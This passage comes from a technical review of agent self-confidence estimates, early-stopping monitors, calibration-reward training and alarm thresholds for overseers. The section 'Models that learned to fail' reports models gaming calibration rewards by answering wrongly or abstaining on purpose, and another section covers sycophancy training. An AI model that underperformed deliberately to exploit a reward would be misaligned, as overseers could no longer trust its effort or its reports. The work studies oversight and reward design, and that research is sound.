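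The researchers then simulated monitors of different quality to find out when stopping runs would help. On Laguna's runs, a monitor needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. The monitors they had tested reached only 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens, probably because a policy with few tokens spends them on tasks the agent usually solves, which leaves few failures to stop.

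These thresholds apply to particular benchmarks and budgets. They also assume that the overseer has good information about difficulty, including each task's average cost, which would not be available for a completely new task. An overseer without that information might benefit even from a weaker monitor.

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Esfandyaridoulabi et al., 2026) reports a more favorable result. Its system stops coding runs that look likely to fail and tries again, keeping the edits already made. It saved 15% to 20% of tokens, with a target of wrongly stopping about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. The system raises no alarms in the first 20 steps and learns partly from pairs of successful and failed runs on the same task. Both choices fit the evidence that signals about an attempt appear late. However, saving tokens, which is what the paper measures, does not necessarily mean solving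 more tasks than a policy that chooses its tasks well.

### When the reason for a low estimate matters

An overseer might reply that a 10% chance of success means the same thing whatever the reason for it. A truthful estimate should take the task's difficulty into account, since the task description is part of the history the estimate is based on.

An estimate that reflects only the task's difficulty is still useful when the alternative to continuing is something other than restarting the task with the same agent. If the overseer would drop the task and use the tokens elsewhere, the decision depends on the chance of success, the value of success and the cost of finishing. Knowing the difficulty also helps someone decide whether to use a stronger model, set a larger budget, ask a human to take over or review the finished work more carefully.

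*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor can save money even if no one knows whether it is detecting the task's difficulty or the state of the run. The monitors are small models trained to predict failure from the last three steps of a coding run. Each agent attempted each test task only once, so the results can't separate the two signals. On SWE-bench Verified, stopping runs of GPT-5.6 Luna reduced the cost per solved task by 4.5% and kept 99% of the successes. On part of SWE-bench Pro, the cost fell by 24%, but the monitor stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded, so the saving is worthwhile only if the overseer can accept leaving those tasks unsolved.

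Even in these cases, the overseer may not need a running estimate. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predicted success on unseen SWE-bench Verified tasks with an AUROC of 0.84, using only the issue, the code, the tests and the reference solution. With the issue text as the only information about the task, they reached 0.79. If a task is too hard, finding out before the agent starts wastes less compute than finding out at step 20. However, these figures pool many agents, and using each agent's average success rate alone gave 0.72, so part of the performance comes from telling strong agents from weak ones.

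The reply fails when the overseer is deciding whether to restart the same task, because whether a restart helps depends on why the estimate is low. Suppose the agent is attempting the second Django bug and its estimate is 10% because the bug is hard. A new attempt would also have a 10% chance, so restarting would throw away the work so far and gain nothing. But if the agent fixes the bug in half of its attempts, and the estimate for this attempt has fallen to 10% because the agent damaged a file, restarting would raise the chance to 50%.

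A rule that responds only to difficulty also treats every attempt at a task alike. If it stops runs with a 10% chance of success, it will stop all ten attempts at the second Django bug, including the one that would have fixed it. Stopping only the nine failures requires information about each attempt. So does choosing the best of several attempts, or deciding which of two runs on the same task to interrupt.

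### Reading published figures

Barkan and colleagues and Kaddour and colleagues ran each task once per model. In their AUROC figures, w is zero because each success is compared only with failures on other tasks. Bulut points out that task difficulty alone could produce any pooled AUROC in such an experiment. The estimates may still contain information about the run, but this design can't show whether they do.

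Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates made before the work began were about as good as those made during it, which is consistent with estimates that mainly reflect difficulty. Barkan and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in a run. The models may have been able to tell how the attempt was going, or they may only have been learning how hard the bug was as they read the code. Neither possibility affects the finding that agents are overconfident, which depends on average estimates and success rates.

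Researchers with only one run per task can still test whether information from the run improves on a prediction made beforehand. Bulut tested this on two small models solving mathematics problems. A baseline that used the question and the model's identity had an AUROC of 0.83, and adding signals from the first 512 tokens raised it to 0.85. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was −0.05 to 0.17, so the test showed no clear benefit but could not rule out a moderate one.

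Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues recommend that evaluations with repeated runs of each task report the within-task AUROC and the share of same-task pairs alongside the pooled AUROC, and measure after a fixed number of steps. The number of tasks with mixed outcomes also matters, because a within-task AUROC from 20 such tasks is much less certain than one from 900.

Results grouped by difficulty can partly substitute for a direct test. Li and colleagues found that AUROC rose after GLM-4.7's last change of direction on hard, medium and easy questions alike, so the agent's confidence probably reflected the attempt once it had settled on its final approach.

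## Training agents to estimate their success

An overseer can correct an agent's estimates without changing the agent. In the example of ten runs, subtracting 30 points from every report removed the miscalibration. Researchers call this kind of correction post-hoc calibration. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts it with calibration-aware training, which changes the model.

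A simple formula fitted to past runs can correct inflated estimates after the fact, bringing them down to the actual success rate, but it leaves the runs in the same order. The estimates that Li and colleagues collected halfway through runs would therefore still have an AUROC of about 0.60. A formula may also stop working when the tasks or the model change. Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, for example, erred in opposite directions.

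Unlike a formula, a second model can read the work before predicting whether it is right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained one to judge a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to HotpotQA questions. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.66, while the answering model's own confidence was no better than chance. On six other question sets, however, the second model's AUROC fell to 0.58 and its ECE rose from 0.07 to 0.24. This approach also requires training and running two models instead of one.

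### Rewarding calibrated answers

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The usual score for a question is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same score as a well-supported answer, and the model gets 0 for a mistake whether it was confident or hesitant.

Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state its confidence and adds a penalty based on the Brier score:

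R = C − (q − C)²

Here C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. A correct answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% earns −0.01.

If the answer has a chance p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²] = p² − (q − p)²

As with the Brier score alone, the model maximizes its expected reward for any given answer by honestly reporting its estimate p of the probability that the answer is correct. Its expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer it considers most likely to be correct.

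Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For many of the questions, they removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer, so that the training data would include cases where low confidence was justified.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Six other sets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
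| Correctness reward | 63% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 54% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, confidence from a second model | 63% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 54% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other question sets, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.21, which is still large but about half that of the untrained model.

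Some of the information was available without the new reward. On HotpotQA, the average probability that the correctness-trained model assigned to its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's 0.69. These averages were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36, but a post-hoc correction might have fixed that. RLCR's advantage was clearer on the other question sets, where its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the token probabilities.

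When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics problems instead, RLCR ranked answers less well than the second model (0.67 against 0.78), though both had an ECE of 0.10. A version first trained on 500 written examples of how to analyze a solution's weak points reached 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 44%, compared with 53% for the correctness-trained model.

Instructions alone improved calibration much less than RLCR did. Telling the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without any such reasoning.

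### Scoring every step against the outcome

RLCR scores one confidence estimate for each answer. An agent on a long task needs to learn from dozens of estimates that no one can check until the run ends. Hathidara scores each estimate against the final outcome.

The method uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the agent attempts the same task several times and training compares each attempt with the group's average. The reward for one step is

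r = w₁[1 − (c − Y)²] + w₂ · 4c(1 − c) + w₃e

- c is the confidence the agent states at that step.
- Y is 1 if the run eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails.
- 4c(1 − c) is largest when the agent reports 50% and zero when it reports 0 or 100%. Its purpose is to keep the agent from always giving extreme answers.
- e is 1 if the agent writes its confidence in the required format and 0 otherwise.
- w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights, set to 1, 0.1 and 0.2 in the basic version for live training.

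The training algorithm then calculates each step's advantage, which determines whether the agent becomes more or less likely to repeat what it did:

A = (Y − Ȳ) + (r − r̄)

Ȳ is the share of attempts at this task that succeeded, and r̄ is the average step reward in the group. If two of six attempts succeed, Ȳ is 1/3, so the first term is +2/3 at every step of a successful attempt and −1/3 at every step of a failed one. The second term depends mainly on the accuracy of the estimate. In a failed attempt, a step where the agent reported 20% earns 0.60 more than a step where it reported 80%.

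The term that favors 50% makes the best report slightly dishonest. With a true chance of success p, the basic version's expected reward is highest at

c = (p + 0.2) / 1.4

An agent certain to fail should therefore report 14%, and one certain to succeed should report 86%. Two of the four versions that Hathidara tested replace this term with one that rewards confidence far from the group's average. Two versions also give successes and failures equal total weight within each group. None of the live experiments used the Brier term without one of these additions.

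### Training on recorded runs

Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B offline, on recorded runs cut into prefixes. The model had to predict the next recorded action and state its confidence. The tests covered ALFWorld, WebShop and TextWorld, which is a set of text-adventure games. The table gives AUROC with steps from all tasks pooled.

| Predictor | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
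| Stated confidence before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Step position and output length alone | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Trained confidence, adjusted for position and length | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Token probabilities before training | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

In two of the three environments, the trained confidence did worse than a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output. The adjusted figures are still above chance, so the model learned something from training besides its position in the run. The WebShop results are especially uncertain because they rest on only about 20 successful steps.

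Part of the improvement came from getting the model to write a number at all. A missing number counted as 50%, and in one WebShop test the untrained model wrote a readable number only 8% of the time. The untrained model's AUROC on steps with a readable number was 0.61 in ALFWorld and 0.62 in TextWorld.

Before training, the average uncertainty in the model's token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence in all three environments. On ALFWorld, it also predicted success better than the confidence the model stated after training. Training made token uncertainty a worse predictor, and its AUROC fell below 0.5 on TextWorld and WebShop. An overseer who already uses token probabilities could therefore lose a working monitor by training the agent to state its confidence.

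The form of the calibration reward made little difference to AUROC. Six forms gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88 on WebShop, compared with 0.56 without a calibration reward. One of the six penalized the absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule and encourages extreme estimates. AUROC depends only on how the estimates are ranked, so it does not show whether they are too extreme. The method of calculating the advantage mattered more. In two training runs, comparing each attempt with the average of the others gave AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.88, while standard GRPO gave 0.61 and 0.68.

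### Training a live agent

In the online experiments, the agent played ALFWorld itself and learned from its own outcomes. Training lasted 120 rounds, each with six attempts at each of four tasks. Hathidara then tested the agent on 128 new tasks. A control version received a reward for the format of its confidence estimates but not for their accuracy.

| Version | Runs that succeeded | ECE, all steps | AUROC, first three steps | Within-task AUROC, first three steps |
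|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.1% | 0.419 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Format reward only | 18.8% | 0.429 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Basic | 19.4% | 0.115 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Equal weights | 19.7% | 0.114 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Distance from average | 18.9% | 0.054 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Both changes | 20.3% | 0.053 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Calibration training brought expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.12 in every version and did not noticeably change the success rate. But much of the drop in ECE came from the agents learning that few steps belonged to successful runs. Successful runs were much shorter than failed ones and contributed about 5% of steps, and average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

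The Brier scores suggest the same explanation. Over all steps, the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054, the same range as an agent that always reported the base rate. In the first three steps, they scored 0.137 to 0.157, at best a small improvement on the 0.15 to 0.16 or so that constant reports would have scored.

After training, the agents were better at ranking early steps, mostly because they recognized hard tasks sooner. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The within-task AUROC, which Hathidara had chosen in advance as the test of success, didn't detectably improve in any version. Only 7 to 13 tasks had mixed outcomes both before and after training, so a moderate change in either direction remains possible.

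In one check, the untrained agent reported 50% at the first step on all 64 tasks when set to choose its most likely output. Training raised the AUROC at the first step from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. At that point the agent has seen the task and chosen one action but has had no feedback, so it can judge little besides the task's difficulty.

The advantage formula shows how the agent could learn this. If all six attempts at a task fail, the first term is zero at every step, but the second term still favors low confidence, including at the first step. The agent therefore learns to report a low number when it sees similar tasks.

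Earlier recognition did not improve the choice of tasks once the agent had taken a few steps. If an overseer had kept only the half of the tasks with the highest average confidence over the first three steps, 36% of those attempts would have succeeded before training and 35% to 36% after it. The only benefit is therefore a useful estimate a step or two sooner.

### Other environments and larger models

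With this method, the agent's success rate on TextWorld rose from 15% to 26%, and its within-task AUROC over the first three steps increased by a statistically significant 0.07 on tasks that allowed a direct comparison. Across all tasks with mixed outcomes, however, the average AUROC rose only from 0.48 to 0.51, where chance is 0.5, and the version with only a format reward reached 0.52. Hathidara could not determine whether the gain came from the calibration reward or from the agent writing its confidence more consistently.

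Live training on WebShop was inconclusive because the agent succeeded in fewer than 2% of its runs. For Qwen2.5-14B on ALFWorld, the pooled AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73, which is a small enough difference that it could be due to chance. Only six or seven tasks had both successful and failed attempts, too few to measure whether the larger model could tell them apart.

These experiments did not test frontier models or day-long tasks. ALFWorld runs had at most 30 steps, and Hathidara trained each live version only once, so some differences between versions may be due to chance. Training on longer tasks would also take much more compute, because a day-long run still provides only one outcome and GRPO needs several complete attempts at each task. More capable agents may also gain less from this training if their failures are harder to predict, as they were on LiveClawBench.

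### How a calibration reward can make failure pay

If the only training reward were the negative of the Brier score, an agent could always earn the maximum, zero, by failing on purpose and reporting a 0% chance of success. An agent that honestly attempted a task with a 70% chance of success and reported 70% would earn −0.21 on average, because the outcome is uncertain.

Adding a reward of 1 for success removes this incentive when there is only one estimate. Under the RLCR formula, an honest attempt has an expected reward of p², which is never less than the 0 an agent gets by failing.

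The same fix doesn't work for the logarithmic score. With a success reward of 1, an honest attempt expects

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

while failing on purpose and reporting a chance close to 0% earns almost zero. The honest attempt is worth less whenever p is below about 0.65. At a 30% chance of success, for example, it expects −0.31. A larger success reward narrows the range but never eliminates it, because the logarithmic penalty for a low report on a correct answer has no limit.

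Scoring an agent at every step can bring the problem back even with the Brier score. Suppose a run of T steps earns 1 for success, minus a Brier penalty of weight w at each step:

R = Y − w Σ (c_t − Y)²

If the chance of success stays at p throughout, an honest attempt expects

p − wTp(1 − p) = p[1 − wT(1 − p)]

Failing on purpose and reporting 0% throughout earns zero, so it pays whenever

wT(1 − p) > 1

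With 50 steps, an agent does better by failing if its chance of success is below 98% at a weight of 1, or below 80% at a weight of 0.1. A constant chance is the worst case, because a truthful estimate that moves toward 0% or 100% has smaller expected errors later in the run. Keeping the total weight wT at 1 or less, for instance by averaging the penalties over a fixed number of steps, therefore removes the incentive to fail whether or not the chance changes.

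A summed score such as the Trajectory Proper Score can therefore be sound for evaluating an agent but bad as a reward for training it. Hathidara's method avoids this problem because the advantage includes the outcome at every step, so a 50-step run has 50 success terms to balance its 50 Brier terms.

### Models that learned to fail

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models exploit such rewards in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions and state its confidence under different reward schemes. The questions came from HotpotQA, with some sources removed, and from two sets of mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy after training.

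| Reward | Failing pays below a chance of | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 63% | 21% | 53% | 32% |
| Brier score only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness + log score | 65% | 20% | 2% | 0% | 27% |
| Correctness + double-weight Brier | 50% | 53% | 10% | 0% | 32% |
| Correctness + Brier | never | 63% | 20% | 51% | 31% |

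Without a reward for correctness, the model almost stopped giving correct answers. With the double-weight Brier score, it lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy HotpotQA questions but more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. It sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

The double-weight Brier score's incentive to fail on hard problems did not always change the model's behavior. On hard BigMath problems, the model was as accurate as under the correctness reward. On DeepMath, the same Brier-based reward reduced its accuracy to zero. Tan and colleagues do not determine when a model will learn to exploit the reward.

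Two other models mostly failed by declining to answer. Under the double-weight Brier score, Qwen3-4B abstained on 53% of hard HotpotQA questions and Gemma 4 E2B on 67%, compared with 6% and 0.3% under the correctness reward. Tan and colleagues warn that overall accuracy could rise during training and hide this problem, since models may give up only on hard questions. Tracking accuracy by difficulty would make the problem easier to see.

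### Keeping the incentive to try

Tan and colleagues prove that a proper scoring rule creates no incentive to fail if, even at the lowest confidence, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. A reward that adds an ordinary Brier score to correctness just meets this condition, because correct and wrong answers both earn zero at 0% confidence. If the Brier score counts double, a correct answer at 0% confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns zero, which violates the condition.

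Giving the log score a small weight and setting a minimum for reported confidence can also make it safe in practice. With a weight of about 0.19 and a minimum of about 0.5%, Qwen2.5-3B was as accurate as when trained with the correctness reward.

Other schemes change the reward for correctness as well as the penalty. In one, a correct answer given with confidence c earns c and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c), which heavily penalizes extreme overconfidence. This scheme meets the condition, but accuracy on easy DeepMath problems was only 33%, compared with 53% under the correctness reward. Tan and colleagues suggest that such penalties favor cautious answers early in training, and that because these answers are less often correct, the model has fewer successes to learn from.

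Removing the reward for failure can still leave little reward for trying. At a 10% chance of success, an attempt that honestly reports that chance earns an average reward of 0.10 under the correctness reward but only 0.01 under correctness plus Brier. This may help explain why Qwen3-4B still abstained on 25% of hard questions after training with the second reward, barely below the 27% before training. Gemma abstained on only 3% under the same reward.

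*UCPO* (2026) addresses a related problem with rewards for expressing uncertainty. It calculates advantages separately for certain and uncertain attempts, and adjusts the reward for uncertainty as the model improves.

A sound reward can still reinforce a model's misunderstanding of the confidence scale. In several of Tan and colleagues' training runs, the model's average confidence settled near 10% while its accuracy improved. In one response, it wrote that the answer came directly from a source, then reported a confidence of 10. The model had apparently treated the 0 to 100 scale as 0 to 10, and training may have reinforced the mistake because it often rewarded low numbers. The problem mostly disappeared when the researchers repeated the training.

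### Training for agreement

Calibration might also suffer when training rewards something else. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested this by training Qwen3-8B to be sycophantic, meaning to agree with users even when they are wrong. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, lost 1 point for contradicting it, and earned a bonus for sounding certain.

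Calibration hardly changed, despite the paper's title. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.097 to 0.103, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.38). The training may have been too weak, because the model often resisted the planted errors at first. Sahoo measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters, so the result doesn't show whether such training would inflate an agent's stated estimates.

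Sahoo then applied a post-hoc correction fitted to 200 of the questions. It adjusted the probabilities of all four answers together, so unlike a simple rescaling, it could change which answer was most probable. On the remaining questions, the corrected ECE was 0.042 for the sycophantic model, 0.037 for a model trained on correct answers, and 0.060 for the original model. Sahoo interprets the gap between the first two as a sign that correction cannot fully undo the effects of sycophancy training. This is weak evidence, because the original model's ECE was higher than both.

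## Setting a rule for when an estimate should raise an alarm

A trigger is the rule that turns an estimate into an alarm, a pause or a stop. If the estimate is truthful, an overseer can derive the rule from costs. Suppose an engineer's review of a run costs 10 and a failure that nobody notices costs 50. If the chance of failure is f, leaving the run alone costs 50f on average, so a review pays whenever

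50f > 10

The overseer should therefore review any run with a success estimate below 80%, which means a chance of failure f above 0.2. This assumes that a review always catches a failure in time to prevent the loss. If reviews catch only half of the failures, a review saves 25f on average and is worthwhile only when f is above 0.4.

Abandoning a run requires a different threshold. Suppose a success is worth $50 and finishing the run would cost another $10. Continuing is worth 50q − 10 dollars, where q is the chance of success, so the overseer should stop only when q is below 20%. The money already spent doesn't matter. The threshold falls as the run nears its end, because stopping saves less. With only $2 left to spend, the overseer should stop only when q is below 4%.

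Neither rule works when the agent is overconfident. In the earlier example of ten runs, the agent reported a 90% chance of success on five runs, two of which failed, and 50% on the other five, four of which failed. The table applies the review rule to those runs, assuming that reviews catch every failure in the runs they cover.

| Rule | Reviews | Unnoticed failures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
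| Never review | 0 | 6 | 300 |
| Review if the agent reports less than 80% | 5 | 2 | 150 |
| The same, after subtracting 30 points | 10 | 0 | 100 |

With corrected estimates, every run has at least a 40% chance of failure and deserves a review. With uncorrected estimates, the rule skips the five runs the agent was most confident about, two of which failed. Real agents' failures can be harder to catch. Gemma's reports on simulated customer service were so inflated that the rule would have flagged few runs without correction, although more than half failed.

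### Watching the level or watching for falls

An overseer might prefer to watch for falls in the estimate. An agent that has dropped from 90% to 60% seems to be in more trouble than one that has climbed from 30% to 60%. But if both estimates are truthful, the two runs have the same chance of success. A truthful estimate already takes account of everything that has happened in the run, including whatever caused the earlier reports to change. In symbols,

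P(Y = 1 | q_1, ..., q_t) = q_t

so once the overseer knows the current level, the earlier estimates add nothing about success. A trigger that responds to falls would flag the first run and ignore the second for no benefit.

A shift can add information when the reports carry a steady bias. Suppose each report is the true chance plus a bias b that stays the same throughout a run, so r_t = q_t + b. The change since the start is then

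r_t − r_1 = q_t − q_1

and the bias has disappeared. If b is the same in every run, the overseer can learn it from past runs and subtract it from the level, which makes the shift unnecessary. The shift is useful only if the bias differs between runs but stays constant within each one. Even then it can mislead, as three invented runs show:

| Run | Bias | True chance | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
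| A | +30 points | 60%, then 30% | 90%, then 60% |
| B | none | 60%, then 60% | 60%, then 60% |
| C | none | 90%, then 60% | 90%, then 60% |

All three runs end with a report of 60%, so an alarm based on the level of the estimate treats them the same. An alarm based on falls in the estimate correctly separates A from B, but it also flags C, which is twice as likely to succeed as A. Subtracting the first report removes the true starting chance of success along with the bias. The change in the estimate is a good guide only when runs start with similar chances, or when the overseer knows the starting chance from another source, such as the agent's record on similar tasks.

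Other distortions can also make the history of estimates useful. For example, if an agent updates too slowly, one fall in its estimate predicts another. In practice, shifts in the estimate have been weak signals, as the SWE-bench Pro experiment showed.

An overseer can learn from past runs how the whole sequence of reports relates to the outcome, without having to guess which distortion is present. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) did this with scores that a separate model gave to each step of a run. At each step, a logistic regression estimates the chance of failure from all the scores so far. On HotpotQA, with false stops limited to 40% of successful runs, a rule based on this estimate caught 78% of failures, while a threshold on the current score caught 36%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the threshold, which stopped only 12% of successful runs, while the other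 rule stopped 31%. Still, if the scores had been truthful, the ideal regression would have returned the current score, and the two rules would have been almost the same. The gap suggests that the scores had errors that a model could learn to correct.

### Checking the same run many times

A trigger that runs after every step has many chances to stop a good run. If each of 20 independent checks wrongly stops 1% of good runs, only 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of good runs survive them all, and the trigger loses the other 18%. The loss would be 1% if every check stopped the same runs, and 20% if each stopped different ones. Checks on one run share much of their evidence, so the true loss is usually between 1% and 20%, and the overseer can't work it out from the error rate of a single check.

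Frequent checking would do little harm if the estimates were accurate. If an overseer stops runs only when their true chance of success is below 20%, fewer than 20% of the stopped runs would have succeeded, however often it checks. But when the estimates are noisy, checking more often makes it more likely that one reading will fall below the threshold by chance.

Sadhuka and colleagues point out that calibration at each step doesn't limit false stops. Calibrated scores match the success rate among runs with the same score, but the false-stop rate depends on how many successful runs receive a low score. For example, if every run scores 30% and 30% of runs succeed, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but a threshold of 40% stops every successful run. On HotpotQA, ending runs as soon as the raw score fell below 0.4 stopped 60% of the successful ones. Recalibrating the scores did not reliably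 keep false stops within the limit either.

A better method is to set the threshold using whole runs. The overseer takes the most alarming score from each successful run in the records, then sets the threshold so that only the permitted share of those scores would cross it. This works even if the checks aren't independent, because each run's worst score already reflects all of its checks. The method does assume that new runs will resemble the recorded ones.

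The number of recorded successes limits what an overseer can promise. To keep false stops below a share α, with a chance of at most δ that the promise is wrong, the overseer needs at least

n = ln δ / ln(1 − α)

successful runs. With δ at 5%, that means 59 successes for a limit of 5%, 149 for 2% and 299 for 1%. The reasoning is that if the trigger really lost 2% of good runs, the chance that 149 of them would all survive is 0.98¹⁴⁹, or about 5%. These are minimums that apply only if the trigger stops none of the runs in the sample. If it stops one, certifying a limit of 2% takes 236 successes.

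### A series of checks with one overall limit

*Doomed from the Start* describes a way to spread a limit on false stops over several checks, which it calls a recall-controlled cascade. Recall here means the share of successful runs that survive every check. The researchers recorded 800 runs for each combination of three small models and two environments, WebShop and a crafting game called TextCraft. The method has five steps:

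1. After each of the first six rounds, a linear probe estimates the chance of failure from the model's activations at the end of its latest action. Each round has its own probe.
2. Each check gets a budget, which is the share of successful runs it must let through. The researchers set its threshold using runs from a fifth of the tasks. They require 95% confidence that the check meets its budget, so a check with too few successes to support that budget stops nothing.
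3. They try six possible budgets at each of the six checks, or 46,656 combinations, on runs from another fifth of the tasks.
4. They keep the combinations whose overall recall exceeds the target by at least 2 percentage points, and choose the one that saves the most tokens. If none qualifies, the system stops no runs.
5. An overseer who needs a guarantee then freezes that combination and tests it on new runs.

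The extra 2 points and the final test are there because the best of 46,656 combinations may have scored best by luck. On TextCraft with Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers repeated the procedure on 20 random splits of the data. Depending on the target, recall fell below it in 6 to 12 of the splits without the extra 2 points, compared with 1 to 4 with them.

The same arithmetic applies to the final test. With 114 successes, an overseer can certify a recall of at most about 97.4%. Certifying 99% requires 299 successes, which takes about 1,500 complete runs if the agent succeeds in a fifth of them.

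The table shows the average share of generated tokens that the cascade saved on the remaining tasks.

| Environment and model | 90% recall | 95% recall | 97% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 45% | 32% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 17% | 7% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47% | 27% | 15% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 21% | 11% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 14% | 12% |
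| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 55% | 42% | 26% |

Average recall stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the target in every case. The cascade also saved more than the best single check did. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop at 90% recall, the single check saved only 8%. The probe's AUROC there rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third, so the earliest point was not the best time to stop a run.

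These savings may not carry over to stronger agents on longer tasks, because the models had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and the runs lasted at most 20 rounds. The AUROCs are also pooled across tasks, so much of the saving may come from abandoning hard tasks that an overseer could have avoided starting.

The method also needs access to the model's activations. When the researchers replaced the probes with a few easily obtained signals, such as token probabilities and error messages, the saving for Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop at 95% recall fell from 42% to 10%.

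### What a monitor has to save

Liang and colleagues built the monitor StopLoss from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It needs only the text of a run. In training, every three-step window from a failed run got the label ABORT. In successful runs, windows from the last two steps got DELIVER and earlier ones got CONTINUE. The failure score is the probability the model gives to ABORT when it has to choose among the three labels. The main version of StopLoss averages the scores of five trained models.

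The system checks a run at steps 5, 8, 11 and so on, and stops it once the score reaches the threshold. To set the threshold for runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, the researchers took the highest score from each of 90 successful runs and chose a threshold that at most 5% of those runs, or four, would reach. These 90 runs used a different collection of bugs from the one used in the tests.

They judge a monitor by the cost per retained solve, which is all spending on the agent and the monitor divided by the number of successes the monitor doesn't stop. Compared with letting every run finish, this cost changes by a factor of

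(1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

where g is the share of the agent's cost that stopping avoids, m is the cost of monitoring as a share of the agent's full cost, and r is the share of successes lost to false stops. Monitoring lowers the cost per solve only if g is greater than m + r.

| Agent and benchmark | Monitor | Successes kept | Failures stopped | Cost of monitoring | Change in cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
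| GPT-5.6 Luna, Verified | StopLoss | 99.0% | 5.0% | $0.44 | −4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Verified | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.8% | 20.2% | $33.20 | +116.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Pro | StopLoss | 72.2% | 43.5% | $0.20 | −24.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Verified | StopLoss | 100.0% | 0.0% | $0.44 | +0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Verified | Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 32.3% | $127.13 | +34.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Pro | Claude Opus 5 | 95.3% | 31.1% | $34.59 | −26.5% |

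Claude Opus 5 ranked runs better than any other monitor in the study, with an AUROC of 0.75 on Sonnet's SWE-bench Verified runs. Stopping runs early saved 16% of Sonnet's cost, but Opus's checks cost 45% as much as running Sonnet on every task. On SWE-bench Pro, the checks cost much less, and using Opus as the monitor reduced the cost per solved task.

The 4.5% saving on Verified is less attractive in absolute terms. StopLoss stopped six of Luna's 119 failures and three of its 306 successes. This saved about $1.50 of the $28.44 that the full set of runs cost, but lost three bug fixes. That is a good trade only if a fix is worth less than about 50 cents, or if the overseer is short of money and has plenty of other bugs to spend it on. Cost per solve is a suitable measure in the second case, because it treats solved tasks as interchangeable.

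On Pro, StopLoss stopped 40 runs that would have succeeded and 30 that would have failed. The threshold was supposed to limit false stops to 5% of successful runs, but it stopped 28% of them, even though the monitor ranked runs about equally well on the two benchmarks (0.61 on Pro, 0.62 on Verified). Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs, which have more checks, contributed to this. That can't be the main reason, because the median successful run had four checks on Pro (16 steps) and three on Verified (13 steps). Successful runs on Pro probably received higher failure scores than those on Verified. A threshold can therefore stop too many successful runs on new tasks even when the monitor ranks runs about as well as before.

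### Evidence that comes late

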